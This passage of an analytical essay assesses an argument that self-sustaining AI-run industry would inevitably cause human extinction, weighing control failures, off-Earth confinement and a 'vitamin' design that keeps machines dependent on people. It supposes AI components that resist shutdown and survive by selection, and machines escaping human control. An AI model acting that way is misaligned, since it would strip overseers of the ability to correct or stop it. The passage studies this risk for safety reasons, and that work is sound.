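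Landry points to the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight in January 2024, after small lapses combined in a way that inspections by the company and its regulator missed. The accident is good evidence that complex controls fail, but poor evidence that failures build up without limit, because investigators traced the cause and airlines inspected similar aircraft. Ellen objects that an aircraft's software is easier to control because it does not keep changing while it runs. A cautious machine industry could also limit its own changes to keep itself easier to control, and accept slower progress.

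Petillo argues that if one system were restrained in this way, somebody else would build an unrestrained one that would outgrow it. That may well happen, but it is the ordinary problem of competition, which arises only if there is a rival. A single coordinating power that prevented rivals from arising would avoid this problem, at least for as long as it could control its own parts. Petillo's summary is meant to apply whether there is one AI system or many, so he can't rely on a rival to show that every system must fail.

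Heavy industry could also grow mostly on planets or moons where nobody lives, as one critic suggested. This would keep its waste heat and chemicals away from people, and the machines would have no need to alter the Earth's atmosphere. Ellen objected that the suggestion assumes an AI that remains aligned with human interests. Petillo added that keeping the machines away from the Earth would take constant vigilance. Both are fair points, since selection could favour machines that returned to use the Earth's resources. Still, guarding the routes between worlds looks easier than controlling every factory on a shared planet, and a failure on the Moon would leave more time to respond.

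The same critic suggested that the AI could move into living tissue, or turn people into software that no longer needed air. Ellen doubts that an AI could keep its abilities in living tissue, and denies that software copies of people would be human. Even if they were, making them would not save the organic people and animals that the argument is about.

Finally, an AI that cared about people could read Landry and Ellen's argument, find it convincing and shut itself down. Petillo says that a system still confined to a laboratory might need only to persuade its operators not to build others like it. But if the system already ran industry across the world, some of its parts might resist the shutdown, and those parts would be the ones that survived. Landry also doubts that an AI that found alignment impossible would go on caring about it. That does not follow, because people often work to limit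 a harm they can't entirely prevent. But an AI's foresight would protect people much more reliably if it came before the machinery could sustain itself.

### The conditions for destructive selection

Of the five conditions in section 4's checklist, only enforcement could still protect people from self-sustaining machines. These machines would have a complete substitute for human labour, so human deaths would not reduce their number and the harm would fall on others. Networks and standard parts would spread a successful variant widely, and damage to the climate or atmosphere could come late. As section 4 explains, wide mixing and delay no longer affect selection when the harm falls on a species that the replicators do not depend on, but they would still affect whether a controller could notice the harm and stop it. Critics and defenders of the argument disagree about how strong enforcement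 would be.

A self-sustaining industry would plausibly become lethal if it kept growing on Earth and nothing made it take account of people. Freitas's heat limits support this without any assumption about machines' goals. Such an industry would also plausibly change in some ways its designers did not intend. Landry and Ellen have not shown that control must always fall short, or that extinction would come within 500 years.

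Two of the inferences fail as Petillo presents them. Imperfect control does not imply that errors will accumulate, and different physical needs do not imply that machines would benefit from making the whole planet uninhabitable. Without a proof of the premise about control, the argument shows a danger but not that extinction is inevitable.

The danger is still a reason to keep machine industry dependent on people. A version of Jacobstein's vitamin design could do this by reserving an essential step for people, such as making a component or authorising a new factory. This would protect people only if machines could not learn to do that step themselves and the people in charge of it cared about everyone else.
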